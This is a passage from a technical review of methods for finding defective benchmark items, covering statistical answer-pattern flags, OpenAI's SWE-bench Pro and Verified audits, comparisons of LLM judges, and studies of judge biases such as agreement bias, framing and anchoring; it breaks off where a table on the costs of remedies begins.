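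Checking many models' answer patterns flagged 874 of the 19,164 items fitted. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single answer that was clearly best, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. One flagged question says that Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150, and 240 isn't among the options.

With a 3% defect rate among more than 18,000 unflagged items, the flags miss about 550 defective items. They catch about 710, so recall is roughly 56%.

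These figures rest on labels from GPT-5.4, which judged each key after reading strong models' arguments for and against it, so the figures may partly reflect one strong model agreeing with others. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that all strong models share. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key for a subjective item.

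Simpler methods did nearly as well at the top of the list. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked items that were mislabelled, with subjective items left out:

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ceilings of 0 and 1 | 98% | 95% |
| How often the ten strongest models miss the item | 89% | 92% |
| Lowest item–total correlation | 98% | 88% |
| Lowest discrimination, two-parameter model | 95% | 73% |

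Someone with time to review only 100 items could use the item–total correlation, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The number of models matters more than the choice of statistic. With 57 models, the ceiling method's precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but it fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

### Replacing the wrong options with cities

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used only three small open models. They replaced every option except the one marked correct with a city name, which should make the answer obvious, and flagged the questions that the models still got wrong. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 60% to 99%.

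In samples of 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, 30 failures remained, and the method had caused 21 of them. For example, one question asks which option is not part of an atom, and Paris is a valid answer. The other nine questions may be faulty. In one of them, a spreadsheet had turned fractions into dates, so 1/6 appeared as "6-Jan".

Song and Park checked their flags against MMLU-Redux's expert labels on 373 questions, nine of which were flawed. The method flagged two questions, both flawed, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. Low recall is expected because when the key is wrong, replacing the other options with three cities also removes the true answer, and the keyed answer may still look better than the cities.

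Song and Park also measured how each model spread its probability over the options it didn't choose. The question rankings this measure produced were almost independent across models, so Song and Park use it only to describe whole benchmarks.

### When answer patterns mislead

Correlation can't be used to check an item that every model fails, because the scores on it don't vary. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Land and Bikel had to leave 27 such items out of their fit, but read them by hand. The answer key was wrong for 22, and the other five had no single best answer. Items that every model misses should therefore go straight to a reviewer, though on a harder exam many of them may just be difficult.

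Strong models can also share a misconception, which makes a correct key look wrong. Land and Bikel's audit flagged six questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, on which weak models had guessed and strong ones had settled on the same plausible wrong option. (The study assumes that GPQA's keys are correct.) A wrong key is harder to notice when it contains the same mistake that strong models make, because the item then looks sound. Models often make the same mistakes, so sixty models provide far fewer than sixty independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

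Leaked items cause a similar problem, because a model that has memorised a wrong key will pass. Newer models are usually both stronger and more likely to have seen the benchmark, so an item with a leaked wrong key can show the same answer pattern as a sound item. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests for leaks by comparing results on the original wording with results on a paraphrase. Agreement with wrong keys can also suggest a leak. One reward model (a model trained to score responses) agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel had flagged, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on the same data, but its answers alone can't prove that.

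The method also assumes that a benchmark measures one ability. If most of an exam is mathematics and the models that do best at it do poorly on law, the few law questions will have low or negative correlations even when their answer keys are right. This may matter less for general-purpose models than for people. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and ability in the others. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that one ability dominates because language models all learn by predicting internet text. If the models are specialised or the subjects are very different, it is safer to calculate the correlations within each subject.

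In coding benchmarks, answer patterns are better for detecting over-strict tests than weak ones. A test that rejects correct solutions can make strong agents fail, as a wrong answer key does. A weak test lets more agents pass, but the strong ones still pass, so the results still fit the agents' overall ranking.

### Combining the two kinds of flag

A judge's assessment of an item and the item's statistics seem to carry different information. In *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a model used written critiques of exam questions to predict which questions test developers would reject. Its predictions hardly correlated with the questions' item–total correlations (−0.06) or discrimination (−0.07).

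When Song and Park also counted flags from a GPT-4o mini judge that looked for badly written questions and options, the number of flagged questions rose from 2 to 11, and the number of flaws found rose from 2 to 4 out of 9. Recall doubled to 44%, while precision fell to 36%.

A larger hypothetical case shows how to use both kinds of flag to set priorities. Take again the benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 defects, and the judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-flag rate. Add a statistical flag with 55% recall and a 1% false-flag rate, close to what Land and Bikel's figures imply. If the two make independent errors, the items divide as follows:

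| Flagged by | Items | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 | 26 | 96% |
| Statistics only | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Judge only | 115 | 22 | 19% |
| Neither | 843 | 5 | 0.6% |

A reviewer should start with the first 42 items, which contain 33 of the 60 defects. The next 115 contain 22 more. Together, these 157 flagged items contain 55 defects, compared with 48 in the 142 items flagged by the judge alone. The judge's written reasons, which the statistics lack, also speed up the review.

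However, the errors won't be fully independent, because the judge is also a language model and probably shares some misconceptions with the models that took the exam. As a result, the top group will contain more sound items than the table suggests, and the bottom group more defective ones. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged items, mixed in with the flagged ones so that they don't know which are which.

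## Audits that ran model and human review side by side

Most studies score a judge against labels that people made earlier, often for another purpose. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI instead had models and engineers review the same suspect tasks in parallel. The engineers called more tasks broken than the models did and reported more than twice as many weak tests.

### OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro

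The audit began with all 731 public tasks and had three parts:

1. An automatic filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it and records of their failures. It flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken.
2. Investigator agents based on Codex examined each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run its tests and study how models had failed. After several independent runs per task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review called 200 tasks broken, or 27% of the benchmark.
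3. In parallel, experienced engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers on each. They called 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark.

OpenAI's main estimate, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, lies between these two results. A researcher made the final decisions in the agents' review, so the figure of 200 doesn't show what the agents would have concluded alone.

The totals also leave open how often the two reviews agreed. Both must have called at least 163 tasks broken (200 + 249 − 286), and at most 200. With the engineers as the reference standard, the agents' review therefore found between 65% and 80% of the broken tasks in the flagged set. The higher figure seems more likely, because OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. (If that statement covers all 286 tasks, it is unclear why the engineers' total was only 249.)

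### What the 74% overlap measures

Both reviews sorted the problems into four main categories: over-strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

The 74% is based on the categories that the agents chose, so it resembles precision and doesn't show what share of the engineers' categories the agents found. Suppose the agents label a task "over-strict tests", and the engineers label it both "over-strict tests" and "low-coverage tests". The task counts as an overlap because the agents' only category matches, even though they missed the low coverage.

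Some of the overlap could also be due to chance. Engineers chose several categories for a task more often than the agents did, and a panel that picked two of the four at random would include the agents' category half the time if they chose only one. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the five engineers had to choose a category for it to count.

Reviewers can put the same gap between tests and instructions in different categories, so some mismatches may not be real disagreements. The categories are also too broad to show that reviewers found the same root cause, since two reviewers can both choose "over-strict tests" while objecting to different tests.

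### Why the agents reported fewer weak tests

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. This gap of 39 tasks is almost as large as the gap of 49 in the total number called broken. Low coverage could therefore explain most of the difference in the totals, but OpenAI doesn't say what the agents concluded about those 39 tasks.

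OpenAI's explanation is that the agents reviewed conservatively, finding the same broad kinds of problem as the engineers but undercounting cases where the engineers saw additional or overlapping problems. For example, an agent may stop after finding an over-strict test and miss an untested part of the feature that an engineer would notice.

That doesn't explain why the shortfall was largest for weak tests. A likely reason is that weak tests leave less evidence for the agents to work from. If a test is too strict, the agents can see a reasonable patch and the check it failed, but a weak test lets an incomplete patch pass, so the run looks like a success. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to list what the instructions ask for and look for behaviour that no test checks. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

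If it is right, the filter probably missed weak tests too, because the filter also relied on records of failures. The engineers never saw the tasks the filter missed, so their 9.4% figure would also be too low. The stronger tests from SWE-ABS support this suspicion. They rejected previously passing patches in almost two thirds of the Pro tasks sampled, though some of those tests may have been too strict.

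A smaller audit, *swe bench pro is even worse*, used Claude to examine 100 Pro tasks chosen at random rather than by a filter, which avoids the filter's bias towards failures. It describes lenient tests as the most common issue. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. One person did the audit, and the write-up doesn't report how many tasks had lenient tests.

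### The 445 tasks that nobody reviewed

OpenAI's engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference fix before reading the model's analysis. This is better than the checks on SPICE and ABA, in which reviewers saw the judge's answer from the start. But the engineers assigned their final labels after reading the analysis, and OpenAI hasn't published their initial judgments, so we can't tell how often the analysis changed their minds. They also reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have led them to expect a fault.

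A more serious limitation is that neither review covered the other 445 tasks. The filter's precision is known, at 87% by the engineers' count (249 of 286), but its recall depends on how many unreviewed tasks are broken:

| Share of the 445 that is broken | Broken tasks in the benchmark | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 249 (34%) | 100% |
| 10% | 294 (40%) | 85% |
| 20% | 338 (46%) | 74% |
| 30% | 383 (52%) | 65% |

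OpenAI's estimate of about 30% in effect assumes the first row. Only a review of some unflagged tasks could show which row is closest to the truth.

The work of Dan and colleagues on the same benchmark suggests that the first row is too optimistic. Their final two model audits flagged 200 tasks. OpenAI's agents also called 200 tasks broken, but the match is a coincidence. Engineers reviewed every flag and rejected those on 45 tasks, most often because the model had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. A last review then covered the whole benchmark. The published totals imply that 323 of the 531 unflagged tasks received a task-specific edit.

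Most of these edits only changed grading files, for example to run fewer unrelated tests. But at least 77 of the unflagged tasks, about one in seven, had instructions that left out something the tests required. Some of the omissions may have been too minor for OpenAI to count the task as broken, and OpenAI's filter may have caught others. Even so, passing a model audit doesn't guarantee that a task is sound.

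### Six counts for one benchmark

Several teams have now decided which of the 731 tasks to distrust:

| Source | Tasks | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, filter | 286 (39%) | Possibly broken |
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | 200 (27%) | Broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Broken |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Repaired or removed |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 (14%) | Repaired |
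| *One to More, More to One* | 113 (15%) | Excluded |

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. The 480 tasks include 247 whose main defect was in the grading program or the computing environment, a kind of defect outside OpenAI's four main categories. Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests, which match OpenAI's categories, account for 190 tasks, or 26%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two teams may have flagged different tasks, and no one has published the overlap.

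The two smallest counts come from teams that started with problems others had already reported. Dan and colleagues report that the 102 repairs in SWE-Bench Pro Verified came from public reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, and were checked with trial runs by models. *One to More, More to One* (2026) used published evidence about individual tasks to exclude 113 from its experiments. Both approaches take little work, but they miss whatever the earlier audits missed, including any problems in tasks nobody has examined.

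SWE-Bench Pro Verified also blocked access to code-hosting websites, where an agent might find the original fix. One model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed, so blocking leaks affected more tasks than the repairs did. A judge that reads only the instructions and tests could not have found this problem, because it depends on what the agent can access during a run.

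### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

In OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified, engineers did the reviewing, but a model's results determined which 138 tasks they saw, namely those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported. The 59.4% of tasks with serious flaws break down as follows:

- 49 had tests that demand particular details of the solution
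- 26 had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't request
- 7 had other problems

These 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason models fail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured this effect in SWE-Gym, the training collection that SPICE's developers had tried to label by hand. In a sample of 512 tasks, they found overly strict tests in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and in 20% of those it sometimes solved.

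The 16% is still a minimum. Choosing tasks that a model fails tends to find over-strict tests and miss weak ones, which help models pass. It also misses over-strict tests that o3 passed by guessing or remembering the original code. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks, checked whether each pull request matched the issue it was supposed to resolve, and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). Even among the easy tasks, which more than 100 of 131 agents had solved, 5.7% had a mismatch.

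### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had put the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified at only 5 to 10%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reached this range in three steps:

1. They took the five best submissions on the leaderboard and found about 80 tasks that none of them had solved. (They give both 80 and 85.)
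2. They read 40 of these tasks and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. Applied to all 80, that rate gives 28 invalid tasks, about 6% of the benchmark.
3. They then assumed the same 35% for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, which raised the total to 10%.

The top of this range is 10% of the benchmark, or 50 tasks. If those are 35% of the difficult tasks, there are about 143 difficult tasks in total. OpenAI examined a similar number, 138, but judged 59% of them faulty, so the two estimates differ mainly in the share judged faulty. The two sets of tasks probably overlap a good deal, but they aren't identical.

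Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the 95% confidence interval for 14 invalid tasks out of 40 runs from about 22% to 50%. A looser standard doesn't seem to explain it either, because Brand and Denain deliberately judged strictly. They rejected one task because its description mentions only negative hours while its tests also try negative minutes, which many reviewers would consider fair. OpenAI's reviewers may have found faults that a smaller team missed, since any of six or more engineers could raise a problem, but this is a guess without a comparison of the verdicts on individual tasks.

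Brand and Denain's range also excludes any faults in tasks that three or more submissions had solved. They were confident in the benchmark partly because three annotators had already approved every task, but OpenAI's later audit showed how much those annotators had missed. OpenAI's minimum of 16% is better supported than the earlier 5 to 10%, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still cites even though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

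### Two judges that flag different tasks

Audits by two language-model judges can differ even more. SPICE rates whether an issue is clear and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. PAIChecker, the judge that Wang, Xu and He built after their manual study, looks for five kinds of mismatch between an issue and its pull request:

- the pull request does more than the issue asks
- the reference fix is incomplete or introduces a new bug
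- the pull request only completes or corrects an earlier one
- someone added necessary details in the discussion, where the agent can't see them
- the tests require exact text or numbers that the issue doesn't give

Three agents search for these mismatches in parallel. A coordinator then removes labels the evidence doesn't support and can report a mismatch outside the five kinds. Finally, another agent reads the changed code and removes labels the code contradicts. On SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, the best version found 91% of the mismatches human annotators had marked and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other tasks.

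Both SPICE and PAIChecker have rated 644 of the SWE-Gym tasks:

| | PAIChecker flags | PAIChecker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE flags | 78 | 65 | 143 |
| SPICE passes | 203 | 298 | 501 |
| Total | 281 | 363 | 644 |

If the two judges flagged tasks independently, their flags would overlap on about 62 tasks (143 × 281 / 644). They overlap on 78. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the association is weak. The judges agree on 58% of the tasks, compared with 54% expected by chance, and kappa is only 0.10.

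PAIChecker and SPICE disagree partly because they check for different problems. Only PAIChecker flagged dask-7305, whose reference fix introduces a new bug, because SPICE doesn't check for that. Only SPICE flagged dask-6862, where a function's name differs from the one in the issue. PAIChecker passed it because the function still does what the issue requires, but a correct solution could fail if the tests call the function by its new name. Both flagged conan-16028, whose pull request adds unrelated tools.

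The human labels for SWE-Gym give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between SPICE and PAIChecker arises because they check for different problems. Faulty reference fixes and follow-up pull requests are the two kinds of mismatch furthest from SPICE's questions, and together they affect at most 259 of the 1,080 mismatched tasks, or 24%. If PAIChecker's 281 flags have a similar mix, at most about 67 are of these two kinds. Even if SPICE passed all 67 of those tasks, they would account for only a third of the 203 flags that only PAIChecker raised.

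The other flags mostly concern extra work, missing details and unstated text, which SPICE should also flag. But the two judges apply different standards to these problems. PAIChecker counts an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for more information or the discussion changed the request, while SPICE judges the issue from its original text. PAIChecker can also flag unrelated work in a pull request when no test depends on it, even though such work doesn't make the grading unfair. The rest of the disagreement must come from mistakes by one judge or the other. SPICE is a likely source, since its developers rejected many of its test labels. Nobody has had engineers review the 268 tasks on which the two judges disagree, so we don't know how many mistakes each one made.

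The evidence a judge is given can matter as much as the defect it is asked to find. Dan and colleagues ran two audits to find tests that demand something the instructions leave out. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, and flagged 161 tasks. The second studied why strong agents had failed, and flagged 54. Only 15 tasks were in both sets, compared with 12 expected by chance. The first audit could find an omission from the task materials alone, while the second could find it only if an agent had failed because of it.

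When two models answer the same question from the same evidence, they agree much more often. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol decide whether each check in a task's fail-to-pass tests might reject a correct fix. Across 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, their flags agreed with a kappa of 0.80. For each flagged check, coding agents then wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. The team counted a task as over-strict only if the tests rejected an alternative and the model that wrote it considered it reasonable. 1,091 of the tasks (55%) met this standard.

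The problems PAIChecker targets overlap only partly with over-strictness. Its human annotators had marked 726 of the audited tasks because the tests or the code went beyond the issue. Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 82% of those tasks and in 37% of the 1,149 tasks without such a mark. The marks are therefore evidence of a real defect, but about four in ten of the over-strict tasks were not marked.

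Unlike OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues included unflagged material in their human review. Two of them judged 45 flagged and 30 unflagged checks without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of the 45 flagged checks require something that neither the task description nor the project's code settles. Among the 30 unflagged checks, one reviewer found three such cases and the other found one. The sample is small and was reviewed by members of the team, but it gives some evidence about what the models missed as well as what they found.

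## Experiments on agreement bias

Judges with plain prompts accepted nearly every defective test suite in SWE-TQ, and judges that had to choose between two sentences rarely rejected the one BLiMP calls acceptable. It is tempting to put all such misses down to agreement bias. But a judge can pass defective work for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose a judge approves the two delivery tests, which miss an order of exactly 50:

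| Possible cause | What happens | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | The judge accepts work unless the fault is glaring | Measure its recall and false-flag rate on many suites |
| Wording | The form of the question pushes it towards one answer | Ask "Do these tests miss anything?" instead of "Are these tests adequate?" |
| Anchoring | It takes something on display, such as the reference fix, as the standard | Remove the reference fix and ask again |
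| Shared errors | It forgets the same case as the author of the tests | Run a mutant, or use a judge that doesn't make this mistake |

A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a flawed answer only after seeing the three passages the answer was supposed to be based on.

Few experiments separate these causes, and most that do concern related tasks, such as grading answers or reviewing code, rather than judging test suites or benchmark items.

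### Judging feedback on student programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often judges accept bad advice. They took 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write comments to help the students fix them. The same models then judged each comment valid or invalid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found 453 of 5,973 invalid (7.6%), because the advice was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

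Most judges flagged less than 25% of the invalid comments (their recall) and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the valid ones (their false-flag rate). A judge with 25% recall and a 4% false-flag rate would agree with the experts on 91% of comments, slightly less than the 92% for a judge that accepted every comment as valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall (53.5%) but also the highest false-flag rate (16.2%).

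Agreement bias may not be the only cause. The judges saw each comment beside a corrected program, which the prompt presented as a teaching assistant's work, so they may have anchored on that program. The comments each model judged also included its own.

### The minority veto and the regression

A majority vote doesn't help much when most of the judges are lenient. With 14 judges, it caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. This caught 30.9%, with a false-flag rate of 4.5%. Even a single-judge veto would have missed 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures), because all 14 judges passed them.

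The team mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments is valid. The veto's largest error on the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. But the estimate is accurate largely because the valid comments it wrongly flags nearly offset the invalid ones it misses. At the published rates, the veto flags about 140 invalid comments and 248 valid ones. The total of 388 is fairly close to the 453 comments that are actually invalid, yet almost two thirds of the flags are wrong.

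Jain and colleagues also used a regression to correct for the judges' leniency. If a share *g* of a model's comments is valid, then for each judge

share passed = *g* × (1 − false-flag rate) + (1 − *g*) × (1 − recall)

For example, if 90% of a model's comments are valid, a judge with 25% recall and a 4% false-flag rate will pass 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93.9% of them. When 14 models judge one another's comments, there are 196 pass rates and 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments, *g*, for each model and two error rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the 196 pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the experts' labels.

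Those labels are essential, because lenient judges reading poor comments can produce the same shares as strict judges reading good ones. Without any labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points. With one labelled set, the regression matched the veto, and with five, its average error on the remaining model was 1.2 points. (The veto's 2.8 is the worst of six errors, so the regression's advantage is probably smaller than it looks.)

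Each labelled set covers all of one model's comments, roughly 900 to 1,200 labels, and labelling five sets took about 200 hours. The regression also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the comments. It corrects only the average, so on a benchmark a similar method could estimate how many items are defective, but not which ones.

### Stating expectations before seeing the evidence

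The term "agreement bias" comes from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025). The team used models that read both images and text to judge about 1,300 records of AI agents using websites and desktop programs. They compared these judgments with the results of the tasks' own grading scripts, after fixing clear bugs in some of the scripts.

In one typical failure, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind put the first search result in the basket, without sorting by price or checking out. The judge accepted this and wrote a justification for it. Yet models can usually describe sensible steps for such a task if someone asks them beforehand. The team therefore split the judgement in two:

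1. The judge sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what good work would look like.
2. It then sees the whole record, along with its own description, and gives a verdict.

The table counts a failed attempt as a defect, and shows five of the 14 judges:

| Judge | Recall, one step | False-flag rate, one step | Recall, two steps | False-flag rate, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
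| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 4% | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 4% | 65% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 6% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 10% | 78% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 14% | 87% | 15% |

All 14 judges caught more failures with two steps, and 13 of them also rejected more successes. Some of those rejections may be justified, because the grading scripts accept an agent that buys the first result without comparing prices if that result happens to be the cheapest.

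Other remedies helped less than the two-step method. On the web tasks, a judge that reasoned step by step had a recall of 47% and a false-flag rate of 10%. Criteria written for the benchmark raised these to 53% and 17%, while the two-step method reached 71% and 16%. Removing the "partial success" label, so that the judge could answer only "success" or "failure", lowered recall from 47% to 36% and left the false-flag rate at 10%.

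Label wording and errors shared by the judge and the agent don't fully explain the bias in this study. It persisted when Andrade and colleagues reordered and rephrased the labels, and when the judge and the agent were built on different models. Live feedback from the two-step judge, the remedy for the bias, also raised an agent's success rate on the web tasks from 45% to 54%, while live feedback from a one-step judge raised it only to 46%. Running the agent with the two-step judge used 2.2 times as many tokens as running it alone.

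### Which way the wording pushes

People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using five models and questions about legal texts. For example, Braun asked neutrally whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", and also asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

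Braun concludes that yes-or-no wording in English pushes models towards the word "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. The published counts suggest something else. In the "disagree" version, "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often models chose "void" under neutral wording. The fairer comparison is with "valid". Here is how often each model endorsed the first option, across the 3,394 English questions:

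| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it …?" (yes) | "Do you agree …?" (yes) | "Do you disagree …?" (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Endorsement fell in every model under all three wordings. The models moved against the statement in the question, the opposite of acquiescence. Part of the drop may come from the neutral question, which always named the endorsed option first and may have led models to choose it more often. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, GPT-4o endorsed the first option more than twice as often with the yes-or-no question as with the neutral one.

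If the English result carried over to test review, a model would flag tests as inadequate more often when asked "Are these tests adequate?" than when given a neutral choice between "adequate" and "inadequate", and less often when asked "Are these tests inadequate?". Nobody seems to have tested this on test suites or benchmark items. *FramingQA* (2026) also found that models contradict themselves about the same fact when the question names a wrong answer instead of the right one. A cautious reviewer could therefore ask both ways and read any item where the answers conflict.

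### Notes, records and reference fixes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only how the prompt presented the code. They asked each judge to choose the better of two candidates, one correct and one incorrect. In some runs, the prompt included a note favouring the first candidate, for example by calling it a refined revision of the other.

One part of the experiment concerns tests directly. In 840 pairs, each candidate was a unit test, made up of an input and an expected output, and the judge had to pick the one with the right output. The table shows how often it did so:

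| Note about the first test | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct test first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct test second | GPT, correct test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% | 77% |
| Refined revision | 88% | 13% | 77% |
| Confident tone | 88% | 12% | 84% |
| Long and detailed | 25% | 75% | 62% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| From a well-known model | 61% | 37% | 63% |

The small Qwen model picked the first test about 87% of the time, whether or not that test was correct. Without any note, its accuracy averaged 50% over the two orders, so it couldn't tell the tests apart and the notes were steering its guesses. In the runs with the correct test first, calling that test "refined" therefore made the model look like a much better judge.

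The GPT model was a much better judge, but some notes still changed its accuracy by about 15 points. Zhao and colleagues ran it only with the correct candidate first to save money. When the note about formatting lowered its accuracy from 77% to 61%, the model could therefore have become biased against the first candidate or judged worse overall. When GPT compared program repairs, the notes hardly affected its accuracy on easy pairs, which stayed between 96% and 98%. On hard pairs, where a reviewer most needs help, its accuracy ranged from 58% to 84%. Presentation seems to matter most when the judge is unsure.

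Judges can also rely too much on a record that looks official. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges checked whether documents were current. When they were also given a record with gaps, they missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the judges again caught most or all of these faults, but their false alarms also rose back to about the level without the record. The fourth judge, Gemma, never caught more than 5 of 24 faults with the incomplete record.

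When a model judges benchmark items, the reference fix is the most obvious thing that could anchor its verdict. When Badertdinov and colleagues hid the fix and the tests from their judge of issue texts, it found more defects, but their reported figures imply that its false-flag rate also rose from about 1% to 5%. Aggarwal and Hu found that hiding the fix made no reliable difference to their judge, which looked for over-strict tests.

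### Mistakes the judge shares with the author

Hiding the reference fix or rewording the question won't help if the judge has the same misconception as the person or model that made the item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured the effect of shared errors by using a judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge passed any wrong answer it would have given itself. It overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

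*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had the judge answer each question before grading someone else's answer. The judge then caught many more wrong answers when its own answer was right, but when its own answer was wrong, it graded worse because it penalised correct answers. The method therefore suits benchmarks the judge can mostly solve, and would work badly on a hard one like Humanity's Last Exam.

Shared errors also limit what a veto can achieve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models repeated that judge's mistake in 82 of them.

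### Judges that reject correct work

In some settings judges make the opposite mistake. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. Each requirement came with one correct and one buggy program. The models gave only a verdict, or a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a proposed fix. The table shows the false-flag rate on one of the three benchmarks, HumanEval, with recall in brackets:

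| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% (98%) | 59% (100%) | 73% (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% (98%) | 34% (99%) | 36% (99%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% (91%) | 23% (93%) | 34% (95%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% (93%) | 31% (85%) | 49% (95%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% (83%) | 87% (93%) | 84% (94%) |

These judges caught most of the bugs but rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in nearly every setting. GPT-4o was also one of the lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus*. There it missed at least 46% of the invalid comments and wrongly flagged at most 16% of the valid ones. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Asking for a fix may lead the model to assume that the program has a bug.

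Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false flags. Almost half (48%) were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Another 14% rested on made-up requirements. A judge of test suites that makes up requirements will report gaps for behaviour nobody asked for. Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Their recall would therefore be considerably lower if a rejection counted only when the explanation identified the right type of bug.

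A judge's verdict can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge underrated the correctness of human-written code, possibly because it is less familiar to a model than generated code. This matters for benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where human developers wrote the reference fixes and tests.

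*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested models as judges of answers to 400 trivia questions and estimated how often each says "correct" when it can't reliably tell. Most judges leaned towards "correct", with estimates from 69% for GPT-4 Turbo to 99% for Llama 2 70B, but the estimate for JudgeLM-7B was only 19%. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the answer. A weak test suite is also incomplete rather than wrong, which may be one reason judges have trouble detecting it.

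### What the remedies cost

Several remedies have measured effects on both recall and false flags, though only the first row of this table concerns benchmark items:

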